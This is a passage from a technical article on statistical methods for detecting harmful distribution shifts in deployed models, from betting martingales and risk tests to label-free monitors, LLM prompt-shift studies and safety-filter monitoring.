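That method treats evidence as the winnings from a series of bets against the null hypothesis. At the clinic, the null hypothesis might be that the model's error rate is at most 15%. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each patient before the label arrives. If the loss $\ell_t$ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, the wealth after $t$ patients is

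$$W_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \big[1 + \lambda(\ell_i - 0.15)\big],$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. With $\lambda = 1$, each error multiplies the wealth by 1.85 and each correct prediction multiplies it by 0.85. At an error rate of 15%, the average multiplier is $0.15 \times 1.85 + 0.85 \times 0.85 = 1$, so the gambler can't expect to gain. At lower error rates, the gambler can expect to lose.

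A quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value is a martingale. For a martingale that starts at 1 and never becomes negative, Ville's inequality states that

$$P(\exists\, t : W_t \geq 1/\alpha) \leq \alpha.$$

Suppose the gambler stops when their wealth reaches 20. The game is fair, so their expected wealth at the end is still at most 1. If more than 5% of such gamblers reached 20, their average wealth would exceed 1. An operator who raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one, however often they check.

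If the clinic's error rate rises to 30%, the wealth typically grows by about 7% per patient and reaches 20 after roughly 42 patients. At 19%, the error rate with the phone line, the gambler loses money because this bet is too large for the small advantage. With a smaller bet of $\lambda = 0.3$, the wealth would reach 20 after about 510 patients. Since nobody knows the new error rate in advance, practical methods adjust the bet as data arrive or spread the money over many bet sizes.

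Bets can also produce a confidence sequence, a series of confidence intervals that hold simultaneously at all times. The operator runs a separate bet against every possible error rate and discards a rate once the wealth from its bet reaches $1/\delta$. By Ville's inequality, the probability of ever discarding the true error rate is at most $\delta$. The lowest remaining rate is a time-uniform lower bound on the model's risk.

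### False alarms and detection delay

The false alarm probability covers the monitor's whole life. Some monitors instead guarantee a minimum average time to a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe how to build one from any sequential test by starting a new copy of the test at every input and raising an alarm when any copy does. If each copy has a false alarm probability of $\delta$, the average time to a false alarm is at least $1/\delta$ inputs, as Lorden proved in 1971. With $\delta = 0.001$, the average is at least 1,000 inputs. Such a monitor may raise a false alarm eventually, but its newest copies have little data from before the shift.

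That history affects detection delay, the time from the start of a shift to the alarm. Suppose the clinic's error rate is 12% for 1,000 patients and then rises to 19%. The running risk passes 15% only after another 750 patients, so a test of the running risk should not raise an alarm before then, even if it has no sampling error. If the error rate had been 12% for 10,000 patients, the delay would be 7,500 patients.

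### Testing for a rise in risk with labels

Podkopaev and Ramdas put the tolerance into the null hypothesis, so that the test ignores benign shifts:

$$H_0: R_T \leq R_S + \varepsilon \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: R_T > R_S + \varepsilon.$$

If the error rate may drift, $H_0$ instead states that the running risk never exceeds $R_S + \varepsilon$. The test has three steps:

1. Before deployment, use labelled source data to compute an upper bound $\hat U_S$ on the source risk that holds with probability at least $1 - \delta_S$.
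2. As labels arrive in deployment, keep recomputing a lower bound $\hat L_T^{(t)}$ on the target risk that holds at all times with probability at least $1 - \delta_T$.
3. Raise an alarm when $\hat L_T^{(t)} > \hat U_S + \varepsilon$.

A false alarm can occur only if one of the bounds fails, so the false alarm probability is at most $\delta_S + \delta_T$. The guarantee requires independent cases and a loss with a known maximum, but it holds under any kind of shift, including a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

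Suppose the clinic's model made 120 errors on 1,000 labelled source patients. The upper bound adds about 2.5 percentage points to the observed 12%, roughly the margin that the researchers found with 1,000 source cases in a simulation. With a tolerance of 3 points, the alarm threshold is 17.5%. The model then starts to misclassify 30% of patients, with the errors evenly spread. Using bets with $\lambda = 0.8$ and $\delta_T = 2.5\%$, the lower bound develops as follows:

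| Labelled patients | Errors | Observed error rate | Lower bound | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12 | 30% | 11.6% | No |
| 60 | 18 | 30% | 15.6% | No |
| 80 | 24 | 30% | Just over 17.5% | Yes |
| 100 | 30 | 30% | 18.7% | Yes |

Smaller rises take much longer to detect. At an error rate of 20%, as with the new virus, the test would need about 1,800 labelled patients even with the best choice of $\lambda$. At 17%, the shift is harmful by the clinic's definition, but the true error rate is below the alarm threshold, so the test would probably never raise an alarm. More deployment data wouldn't help, because it wouldn't reduce the 2.5-point margin on the source risk. The clinic would need more labelled source patients for that.

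In their own simulation, Podkopaev and Ramdas used two overlapping classes and changed the share of positives, which was 25% on the source. The model's source error rate was about 13%, and with a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the shift became harmful when positives exceeded about 44%. They tested 20 shares between 10% and 90%, with 250 runs per share and 2,000 inputs per run. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that doesn't use the variance of the losses, detected fewer of the harmful shifts and needed more inputs than bounds that adapt to the variance.

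The tightest of these bounds assume that the error rate in deployment is constant. The researchers used a separate bound on the running risk for error rates that drift. They raised the share of positives from 25% to 85%, in steps of 10 points after every 200 inputs, and the test consistently detected the harm.

One study tested for a 10-point rise in the error rate on handwritten digits after altering the images in several ways. Only moving the digits within the image consistently caused such a rise, though to a person this looks milder than blur or an added zigzag. The study also added three strengths of fog to CIFAR-10 photographs for a model that returns a set of possible labels. Only the heaviest fog consistently raised the share of sets missing the right label by more than the tolerated 5 points.

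Delayed labels don't invalidate the false alarm guarantee, but they delay the alarm. Unrepresentative labels are a more serious problem because they can hide a harmful shift, as when a churn model receives the labels for renewals first. Because the test tracks average risk, it can also miss harm to a small group of patients if the model improves for everyone else.

### Conformal test martingales

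Other sequential tests bet against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. A conformal test martingale gives each labelled case a conformity score $a_i$, which is low when the case is unusual. In regression, for example, the score can be minus the size of the model's error. The newest case then gets a p-value based on its rank among all the cases so far:

$$P_n = \frac{\#\{i \leq n: a_i < a_n\} + u\,\#\{i \leq n: a_i = a_n\}}{n},$$

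where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If the newest of 100 cases has the third-lowest score, with no ties, its p-value is between 0.02 and 0.03. When all the cases come independently from one distribution, the p-values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The gambler bets that they won't, and Ville's inequality limits the false alarm probability as before.

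Podkopaev and Ramdas tested this method on their two-class simulation, with 50 runs of each scenario. When the data had already shifted before the first case, the martingale did not detect the shift, because the shifted cases were consistent with each other. When 100 source cases came before the shift, it still detected the shift in only a small fraction of runs, although the model's accuracy had fallen by more than 10 points.

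Under gradual drift, the martingale behaved similarly whether the share of positives rose from 10% to 45%, which was largely benign, or from 50% to 85%, which was harmful. The only changes it detected consistently were sharp ones. Its wealth can also start to fall after a shift, once the shifted data have become the norm.

The comparison used only one simple betting strategy, and an operator could start with a much larger reference sample than 100 cases. A better strategy would probably detect more shifts, but the method still wouldn't test for harm, because its null hypothesis isn't about the model's risk.

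*WATCH* (2025) uses weighted conformal martingales to monitor deployed AI. In weighted conformal methods, each case counts towards the ranking in proportion to its importance weight. If the change is a pure covariate shift and the weights are right, a new case's p-value is still equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A growing martingale is then evidence of some other change, such as a concept shift.

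That still doesn't separate harmful shifts from benign ones. In the earlier binary example, the covariate shift was harmful at a tolerance of 2 points, but correct weights would remove the evidence for an alarm. A concept shift that made the labels easier to predict could trigger an alarm.

### Correcting many predicted labels with a few true ones

Operators often have some labels but too few for a quick alarm. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* extends the test for a rise in risk to this situation. A second model predicts labels for the unlabelled inputs, and a small labelled sample shows how far those predictions distort the estimated risk. For one batch, the estimate is

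$$\hat R = \eta\,\bar\ell_{\text{pred}}^{\,\text{unlab}} + \big(\bar\ell_{\text{true}}^{\,\text{lab}} - \eta\,\bar\ell_{\text{pred}}^{\,\text{lab}}\big).$$

The three averages are the deployed model's loss against predicted labels on unlabelled inputs, against true labels on labelled inputs, and against predicted labels on the same labelled inputs. The number $\eta$ controls how much the estimate relies on predicted labels.

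Suppose $\eta = 1$ and the predicted labels imply an error rate of 20% on 1,500 unlabelled inputs. On 100 labelled inputs, they imply 15%, but the true rate is 18%. The predicted labels understate the error rate by 3 points there, so the corrected estimate is 23%.

This estimate is right on average even if the second model is poor, as long as the labelled inputs are random draws from the current target distribution and the operator chooses $\eta$ using only earlier data. The test applies a time-uniform lower bound to the running average of these estimates, so its guaranteed limit on false alarms holds regardless of how accurate the predicted labels are.

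A good second model makes the estimate less noisy. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the predicted and true losses, and the batch has $n$ labelled and $N$ unlabelled inputs, the best choice of $\eta$ reduces the variance by a share of

$$\frac{\rho^2}{1 + n/N}.$$

With one labelled input for every 15 unlabelled ones, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance by 23% and a correlation of 0.9 by 76%. If the correlation is zero, the best $\eta$ is zero too, and the method becomes the ordinary test with labels.

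The experiments used that ratio, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs at each time step. In one, the researchers gradually added noise to CIFAR-10 photographs, and the running risk passed the limit at step 600. The ordinary test raised an alarm at about step 800 and the prediction-powered one at about 760. A monitor that used no labels raised no alarm.

In another experiment, a small language model answered multiple-choice questions that became harder from step 200. The running risk passed the limit at step 280. The ordinary test raised an alarm at about step 530, and the prediction-powered test at about step 500. With $\eta$ adjusted automatically, the average alarm time depended on the quality of the second model, ranging from step 509 with the weakest labeller to step 450 with GPT-4.1, the strongest.

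These gains are modest. In the image experiment, about 11,000 unlabelled inputs saved 40 steps, and therefore 40 true labels. That is worthwhile if each label takes a doctor's time and the predictions take little compute. The researchers also allowed a total false alarm probability of 25%, which many operators would consider too high, and a stricter limit would lengthen every delay.

The method can fail after a shift if the labelled cases don't represent the current inputs. Suppose a bank learns the true labels only of payments that its fraud model has flagged. If fraudsters find a kind of payment that the model never flags, the labelled sample contains none of the new errors, and the correction can't account for them. Labels that arrive months later describe an earlier distribution, so the operator can use them to test the risk at that time but not the current risk.

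### Replacing true errors with predicted ones

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, remove the need for labels in deployment. They train a second model on labelled source data to predict the size of the deployed model's error on each input. They use these predictions only to flag inputs where the error is probably large. To do this, they choose one threshold for predicted error and another for true error, so that most inputs above the first are also above the second. The monitor then tracks the share of deployed inputs that are flagged.

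Some flags are wrong, so the monitor has to subtract them. Leaving sampling error aside, the test uses the inequality

$$P_T(\text{large error}) \geq P_T(\text{flagged}) - P_T(\text{flagged, no large error}).$$

The last term is unknown without labels. Amoukou and colleagues assume that, on average over the deployment so far, it is no higher than on the source. Suppose that, of every 100 source inputs, the model makes large errors on 12 and the monitor flags 10, of which 8 are large errors and 2 are false flags. If the monitor has flagged 20 of every 100 deployed inputs, the assumption implies that at most 2 of those are false flags, so the model makes large errors on at least 18 of every 100 deployed inputs, compared with 12 on the source.

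The first version of the test compares this 18% with the source total of 12%. The second compares it with the 8% that the monitor caught on the source, so it raises alarms sooner. But the second version's guarantee covers only the large errors that the monitor catches. If the shift makes those errors more common and the ones the monitor misses rarer, this version can raise an alarm when the total hasn't increased.

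In tests on data with known labels, the assumption held only about half the time. When it failed, the excess of false flags was often less than 1 percentage point. That is reassuring if the tolerance is several points. But the false alarm guarantee doesn't strictly apply when the assumption fails, unless the operator subtracts an allowance for the excess, which no one can measure without target labels.

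They used the second version in their main experiments. They trained random forests on four tabular datasets with part of the data missing, then gradually brought the missing cases back in deployment. The monitor caught 83% of harmful shifts on average, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler monitor, which treated the predicted errors as if they were true, caught 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. The two sets of figures aren't quite comparable, because they judged each monitor against the alarms it would have raised with true errors. Of the 7,273 shifts, 2,971 counted as harmful for the first monitor and 1,218 for the simpler one.

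A test on US census data used real differences between states and years. The deployed models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and any increase in error counted as harmful.

| Monitor | Harmful shifts caught | False alarms among all alarms | Average alarm time (shift at input 3,300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of likely large errors | 48% | 1.9% | Input 3,727 |
| Average predicted error | 1% | 19% | Input 4,945 |

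Only about one in 50 of the better monitor's alarms was false, but it missed half the harmful shifts. An alarm was therefore much stronger evidence that risk had risen than the absence of one was that it had not.

This method would miss the rise in errors caused by the clinic's new virus, because the share of flagged patients would stay the same. It can also raise a false alarm if inputs that look difficult become more common but the deployed model handles them well. The share of false flags then rises above its source level, which breaks the assumption.

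### Disagreement among plausible models

Another way to do without labels is to ask whether other models that fit the source data would make different predictions on the new inputs. The error ceilings of Rosenfeld and Garg use a similar idea, with a critic trained to disagree. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, turn disagreement into an alarm with a method called D3M:

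1. Train the network with a Bayesian last layer, which represents a range of plausible final layers instead of a single one. The deployed model uses their average prediction.
2. Draw many batches of source inputs held back from training. For each batch, sample a number of plausible models and record the highest share of inputs on which any of them disagrees with the deployed model.
3. Compute the same maximum for a batch of deployed inputs, and raise an alarm if it is at or above the $1 - \alpha$ quantile of the source values.

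Suppose $\alpha = 10\%$ and the maximum disagreement is below 6 inputs in 90% of batches of 20 source inputs. D3M then raises an alarm if some plausible model disagrees with the deployed one on 8 of 20 new inputs. The monitor doesn't need the training data after the second step, which is useful when privacy rules prevent a hospital from keeping patients' records alongside the model.

The table gives the share of harmful shifts that D3M and two other monitors caught at $\alpha = 10\%$. Detectron is an earlier method that trains new disagreeing models for each batch. The output test looks for a change in the deployed model's outputs. The heart disease data and the tissue images each came from different hospitals, and CIFAR-10.1 is a newer collection of photographs in the style of CIFAR-10.

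| Data | Inputs per batch | Output test | Detectron | D3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 10 | 13% | 24% | 38% |
| Heart disease | 50 | 46% | 82% | 69% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 7% | 37% | 40% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 50 | 12% | 83% | 74% |
| Tissue images | 10 | 16% | 97% | 89% |
| Tissue images | 50 | 87% | 96% | 99% |

D3M did well with very few inputs, but its results on heart disease varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points at 50 inputs. These three datasets contained only harmful shifts, so they can't show whether a monitor ignores benign ones. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues used hospital records to predict death within 14 days. They trained a model on data from before 2018 and monitored it on later data, half a year at a time. Performance hardly fell, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients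 in deployment, performance clearly dropped, and D3M and the other monitors all detected the change.

The theory covers an idealised version of D3M that searches every plausible model. It assumes two classes and a covariate shift that leaves the labelling rule unchanged. Given enough training data, the chance of an alarm on a batch without a harmful shift is then little more than $\alpha$. A shift counts as "harmful" here if some plausible model disagrees with the deployed one more often on the target than on the source, which can happen even when the deployed model is still right about every input.

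Amoukou and colleagues describe a case where a disagreement monitor raises a false alarm. A classifier is perfect on the source data and stays perfect when its inputs move to a new region. Another classifier fits the source data equally well but draws a different boundary in the new region, so the two disagree there and the monitor raises an alarm. The disagreement shows that the source data don't determine the right answers in the new region, but it doesn't show that the deployed model's answers are wrong.

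They also compared their monitor with Detectron on health survey data. With 8,593 deployed inputs, Detectron caught 98% of harmful shifts, but 60% of its alarms were false. Their monitor caught 74%, with 4% false alarms. On the first 1,000 inputs, which contained no shift, Detectron raised an alarm in 1,493 of 1,700 trials. A valid test should seldom reject unshifted data, so some of those false alarms may come from how the researchers applied Detectron to this task.

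Disagreement monitors can miss harmful shifts too. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if the greatest disagreement among plausible models is no larger on the target data than on the source data, the idealised monitor has little power to detect harm, however many inputs it receives. This can happen when the deployed model is poorly trained, because many different models then fit the source data about as well as it does. The theory doesn't cover concept shift, and D3M would also miss the clinic's new virus.

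D3M is also a test for a single batch. If an operator applied it to 30 independent, unshifted batches at the 10% level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 96%. Using it every day would require a correction for repeated testing, which would make small shifts harder to detect.

### Testing whether the new inputs are worse

The test of no adverse shift also works on batches, but it can use almost any outlier score. Its null hypothesis is that the new sample is not substantially worse than the reference sample. The test compares the two samples' scores using a form of AUROC that gives more weight to the highest scores. If deployed inputs become more typical, an ordinary two-sample test can raise an alarm, but this one shouldn't.

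A test's result depends on what its score measures. One demonstration used the iris dataset, which contains measurements of 150 flowers from three species, with two thirds of the flowers as the reference sample. When the split was random, and so contained no shift, a score from a domain classifier raised a false alarm, with a p-value of about 0.004. Scores based on prediction errors, model uncertainty and each flower's isolation gave no strong evidence of harm.

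In a second split, the new sample contained the most typical flowers, those from the densest part of the data. As expected, the isolation score again gave no alarm. But the scores based on prediction errors and uncertainty showed an adverse shift, because two of the species overlap in that dense region and the classifier often confuses them. An operator who used only the isolation score would have missed this shift towards familiar inputs on which the model makes more mistakes. The score based on prediction errors measures the harm directly, but it needs labels.

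## Language models: unfamiliar compared with what?

The monitors described so far compare new inputs with data from a known source distribution. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, has no obvious source distribution. Developers first train it on a vast mixture of text (pretraining), then fine-tune it on a smaller set of example prompts and answers, and they often disclose neither dataset. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* lists the training data for two of the four safety classifiers it examines, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, only as "proprietary".

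Even a full copy of the pretraining data wouldn't help much in identifying unfamiliar prompts. It would probably contain code, recipes, court rulings and arguments about football, so almost any prompt would resemble something in it.

Mistakes are also harder to define. A classifier picks from a fixed list of labels, so its answer can be checked against the correct label. A language model can answer the same prompt in many ways, and whether an answer is good enough depends on the task. A three-line summary of a medicine leaflet may suit a patient who wants to know what the medicine is for, but mislead one who needs to know the side effects. There is no source risk to compare with until the operator has chosen a set of prompts and a way to mark the answers.

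### Substitutes for the source distribution

In practice, people compare new prompts with a narrower collection of text, and the choice of collection determines what an alarm means. The preprint on safety classifiers uses a window of past traffic. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, use the fine-tuning prompts. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, use a set of texts they consider safe.

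Suppose a patient asks the clinic's chatbot for a poem for a retiring nurse. If other patients have been asking for poems all month, the request is familiar compared with past traffic. If the developers fine-tuned the model only on medical questions, the request is unfamiliar compared with that training data. It fits a list of approved uses only if the list covers poems. The model may write a good poem whether or not the request counts as unfamiliar.

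Past traffic is the easiest reference to collect, but it includes whatever misuse was already going on. If people were attacking the chatbot throughout the reference month, further attacks of the same kind will look normal.

### How much users' prompts change

Seegmiller and Preum's study, published in April 2026, measured how prompts shift and how well fine-tuned models perform when they do. It used WildChat, a collection of a million prompts from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for their data. The researchers kept about 479,000 conversations classified as English and used only the first prompt and answer from each. They divided these separately by time into 12 successive periods, by user into eight groups (based on how early people joined and how often they wrote), and by location into nine places, such as California, Paris and Tokyo.

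This gave 192 pairings of training prompts with later or different prompts. For each pairing, they ran the same contest:

1. Fine-tune a model on the training prompts, with the answers from OpenAI's models as examples to copy.
2. Fine-tune a rival copy on prompts from the same group as the test prompts, leaving out the test prompts themselves.
3. Have both models answer 100 test prompts.
4. Ask GPT-4o, a larger language model, which answer is better.

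They repeated the contest with three fairly small base models, Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. The models had to follow users' instructions, which ranged from making up sentences to writing job applications.

They also measured the shift in several ways, all without labels. MAUVE groups prompts by meaning and compares how often the two collections fall into each group. It is close to 1 for similar collections and close to 0 for very different ones. The Δ-score is the probability that a random new prompt is at least as typical of the training prompts as a random training prompt is, so it equals 0.5 when nothing has changed. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to the fine-tuned model:

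$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid y_{<i})\right).$$

Here $p(y_i \mid y_{<i})$ is the probability the model assigns to token $y_i$ (a word or part of one) given the tokens before it. A model that gives every token a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20.

| Difference between training and test prompts | MAUVE | Δ-score | Contests lost | Contests won | Ties |
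|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 0.44 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 0.47 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 0.37 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| None (random samples) | 0.96 | 0.50 | – | – | – |

The average loss rate was 73%. As the gap between the training and test prompts grew, the shift increased, as measured by a lower MAUVE score, and the older model lost more contests. For example, a model trained on prompts from months 0 to 3 lost 53% of contests on month 7 prompts against a model trained on months 0 to 7.

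The relationship does not hold across the rows of the table. User groups had the smallest shift by MAUVE, yet the models lost almost as often as they did between places, where the shift was very large. Perplexity was even slightly lower for new user groups than for random samples, so an operator who relied on it would have seen nothing unusual, although the models lost 87% of contests in that setting. Seegmiller and Preum suspect that pretraining had already made the new prompts predictable for the models.

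The choice of comparison model explains part of the contrast. In the tests over time, that model was trained on all months up to the test month, so in the example only about an eighth of its data came from month 7. In the other tests, all of its data came from the matching group. The lower loss rate in the tests over time therefore doesn't show that shifts over time do less damage.

The losses between user groups and places are also suspiciously lopsided for models that learned from the same kind of answers. Some frequent users sent the same template repeatedly with small changes, so a rival could have trained on near-copies of its test prompts even though the researchers had removed exact duplicates. Training both models on random samples as a control would help show how much of the loss comes from the shift. The shift between places may also include a change of language, since one of the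 prompts the study gives as typical of Paris is in French.

A loss rate of 88% means that GPT-4o preferred the rival's answer in 88% of comparisons, perhaps by a small margin, not that 88% of the answers were bad. The test compares the two models only on the target data, so it doesn't show whether the shift was harmful. A model could answer new users as well as old ones and still lose to a rival trained on the new users' prompts. The results are good evidence that training on matching data can help, but they don't measure how much a deployed model has deteriorated.

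### Modelling acceptable text

Most safety filters learn from examples of harmful text, so they may miss new kinds of attack. Trust The Typical (T3) learns only from acceptable text and flags anything too far from it. It works as follows:

1. Collect a reference set of safe texts. The main one had about 40,000, largely instructions that people had given to chatbots.
2. Use three embedding models to turn each text into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together.
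3. Around each safe text, draw a ball just large enough to reach its $k$-th nearest safe neighbour. For a new text, record whether it falls inside any ball and how many balls contain it.
4. Draw a similar ball around the new text, reaching its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other new texts. Record whether any safe texts fall inside it, and what share of them do.
5. Fit a statistical model to these measurements for safe texts, and flag a new text if its measurements are improbable.

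The count in the third step, which the method calls density, is a relative of the nearest-neighbour score for images. With $m$ safe texts $x_1, \dots, x_m$ and a ball $B_k(x_i)$ around each, it is

$$\text{density}(y) = \frac{1}{km}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\{y \in B_k(x_i)\}.$$

If a new text comes from the same distribution as the safe ones, it falls in any given ball with probability $k/m$. It therefore lies in $k$ balls on average, while a text far from all the safe ones lies in none. The balls are larger where safe texts are sparse, so a rare but acceptable topic doesn't automatically look suspicious.

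Ganguly and colleagues tested two versions of T3 against existing filters. The table gives each filter's false positive rate, the share of safe texts it wrongly flags, when it catches 95% of the harmful ones. The T3 figures are for the version that uses a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around a single group of data.

| Collection of harmful texts | T3 | Best other filter |
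|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 2% | 52% |
| Davidson (hate speech) | 4% | 11% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 17% | 14% |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 17% | 67% |
| JailbreakBench (harmful requests) | 45% | 67% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 59% | 36% |
| XSTest (harmful requests) | 88% | 74% |
| OR-Bench (harmful requests, tested against safe ones that look harmful) | 25% | 15% |

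T3 did extremely well on some collections without training on any harmful examples. But the claimed 37-fold improvement on OffensEval is relative to a filter with a false positive rate of 75%. Perspective API, a commercial service for scoring toxic comments, had a rate of 52% in the same test, and T3's improvement over it is about 26-fold. On four of the eight collections in the table, another filter did better than T3.

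An operator also can't choose a new threshold for every kind of attack. A threshold that flags only 2% of safe texts would catch far fewer than 95% of the requests in HarmBench. If 100 of 10,000 prompts are harmful, a detector that catches 95 of them would also flag about 200 safe prompts at the false-positive rate for OffensEval and about 5,800 at the rate for HarmBench.

T3 still has practical advantages. With 1,000 safe texts as a reference, its AUROC was already about 0.9. It can also check an answer while the language model is writing it, so the system can stop the answer partway. Checking every 20 tokens added 1.5% to the running time with 500 prompts and 6% with 5,000.

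### Unfamiliar prompts and harmful prompts

A prompt can be unfamiliar without being harmful. When Ganguly and colleagues used mathematics problems as the reference, nearly every detector could distinguish them from questions about philosophy, literature or cooking. A tutoring company might well want its chatbot to decline a harmless request for a recipe because it is off-topic.

Many of the safety tests don't separate the two properties. For OffensEval, the safe texts were mostly instructions to chatbots and the harmful ones were social media posts. A detector could do well just by recognising social media posts, so the result doesn't show how many harmless posts it would flag. On OR-Bench, where the safe and harmful prompts came from the same family of datasets, T3's false positive rate was much higher than on OffensEval, even though the researchers fitted it to safe prompts from that family.

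The tests in other languages have a similar problem. T3's performance was nearly constant across more than 14 languages, but Ganguly and colleagues describe the reference as English text. If the reference was in English, a detector could catch the harmful German prompts by flagging every German prompt.

Harmful text can also look familiar. In one test, the reference was a set of chatbot answers that people had preferred, and the methods had to flag the answers they had rejected. Some pairs differed by only a word, and even the preferred answers contained profanity. No method did much better than chance. T3 did much better on harmful requests disguised as students' questions, with a false positive rate of 4.4%. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that the method depends on a carefully chosen reference, but it is unclear which reference they used. The main text lists three sources for the safe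 texts, while an appendix adds a fourth, the same collection of preferred answers that they criticise for its toxic content.

The composition of the traffic may matter as much as the reference, because the size of the ball around a new text in step 4 depends on the other new texts. In a benchmark with hundreds or thousands of harmful texts from one collection, a harmful text's nearest new neighbours are probably harmful too, so the ball is small and contains no safe texts. In live traffic, most of its neighbours would be ordinary prompts, and the larger ball might contain safe texts. When the researchers removed the measurements from step 4, the false positive rate on four benchmarks rose from less than 2% to between 21% and 35%. The higher rates may better indicate how T3 would perform where attacks are rare.

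### Monitoring the scores of safety classifiers

Operators can also watch for changes in the output of a safety classifier, which gives each prompt a probability of being harmful. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, an unreplicated single-author preprint from June 2026, tested this with four classifiers. The monitor stored the first 100 or 200 scores as its reference and used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare them with a sliding window of the same size.

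Each test stream began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 from one of five altered collections: paraphrased harmful prompts, prompts that mixed languages, harmful passages inside long conversations, real attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and prompts with computer-generated endings designed to fool a classifier. The 800 trials covered every combination of four classifiers, five collections and two window sizes, with 20 random repetitions of each.

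A trial counted as a detection only if the alarm came after the change and a matching stream of harmless prompts raised none. By this standard, the monitor succeeded in 694 of 800 trials (86.8%). It raised an alarm at some point in every trial, so the failures were false alarms, not missed shifts. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was about 40 prompts, but it varied with the classifier. For paraphrased prompts, the delay was 28 prompts with a classifier called DeBERTa and 86 with ShieldGemma.

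According to the preprint, the experiment measured detection of a constructed change in scores, not lost accuracy. The streams went from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, so even a perfect classifier's scores would have jumped, and an alarm could mean that the classifier was working. If an attack instead made harmful prompts score like ordinary harmless ones, the classifier would misclassify all of them and the monitor would have no change in scores to detect.

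A fault in the test data shows that the monitor also responds to harmless text. The software cut every prompt to 1,000 characters, which removed the harmful passage from 200 of the 300 long conversations. The classifiers received only the harmless text around it, but the monitor still detected the shift.

Another experiment tested the monitor on a more varied mix of 3,768 prompts from general chat, code, creative writing and other sources, excluding any that DeBERTa scored as harmful. With thresholds set on more uniform prompts, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the thresholds on the mixed prompts reduced it to 2.6%. The reference therefore needs to include the variety that the operator considers normal.

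Creative writing caused most of the extra alarms. DeBERTa had scored 62% of the creative prompts as harmful, and the author removed those before the test. If those prompts were harmless, the classifier was wrong about most of the creative writing it received. An alarm about a sudden influx of creative prompts would be a useful warning of lost accuracy, although this experiment counted alarms about the remaining prompts as false. Recalibrating the monitor on all the creative prompts would stop the alarms without correcting the classifier.

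### Connecting an alarm to a loss

None of these studies shows that an alarm corresponds to a measured rise in a deployed model's risk. Seegmiller and Preum come closest, reporting losses that grow as prompts age, but they set no alarm threshold and compare each model with a rival instead of its own earlier performance. T3's tests use labels for harmful text, but they don't measure how the protected language model would have responded to it. A harmful request may do no damage if the model refuses it, and wrongly blocking a safe one denies a user an answer.

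To connect an alarm with risk, an operator has to mark some answers. The clinic could randomly sample prompts from before and after the alarm, have a nurse mark the chatbot's answers by the same rules, and compare the shares of unacceptable ones. Suppose the nurse rejects 16 of 200 earlier answers and 36 of 200 later ones. The estimated error rate rises from 8% to 18%, an increase of 10 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 17. If the clinic tolerates a rise of 3 points, this is fairly strong evidence of harm, regardless of what the detector compared the prompts with.

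## From an alarm to an expected cost and a decision

The system keeps making predictions while a sample of its answers is being marked. Until the marking is done, the operator can provisionally estimate the error rate and what the errors will cost by combining the detector's flags with accuracy figures from before deployment. *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues, 2025) does this with an event tree, a diagram that aerospace and nuclear engineers use to trace how one event leads to another. Each branch has a probability, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of the outcome at its end.

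The simplest tree splits first on whether the input is familiar or shifted (from conditions unlike those in the source data), and then on whether the model's prediction is right or wrong.

### Correcting the share of flagged inputs

The first split requires the share of inputs that are shifted. The share that the detector flags is a poor substitute, because the detector misses some shifted inputs and flags some familiar ones. If a share $\pi$ of inputs are shifted, and the detector catches a share $d$ of those and has a false positive rate of $f$, the share it flags is

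$$q = \pi d + (1 - \pi) f.$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

$$\hat\pi = \frac{q - f}{d - f}.$$

Suppose a detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% flags 200 of 1,000 inputs. The estimated share of shifted inputs is $(0.20 - 0.05)/(0.90 - 0.05) = 17.6\%$, or about 176 inputs. The 200 flagged inputs would then include about 159 of the 176 shifted inputs and about 41 of the 824 familiar ones.

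The formula is the confusion-matrix correction for label shift, with the detector as the classifier and "familiar" and "shifted" as its two classes. A weak detector therefore makes the estimate unstable here too. With the detector above, an error of 1 percentage point in the flagged share moves the estimate by 1.2 points. On Office-Home, a set of pictures of household objects, the best detector that Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues tried had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on shifted and on familiar inputs) of only 0.61. For that detector $d - f$ is 0.22, so the same error moves the estimate by 4.5 points.

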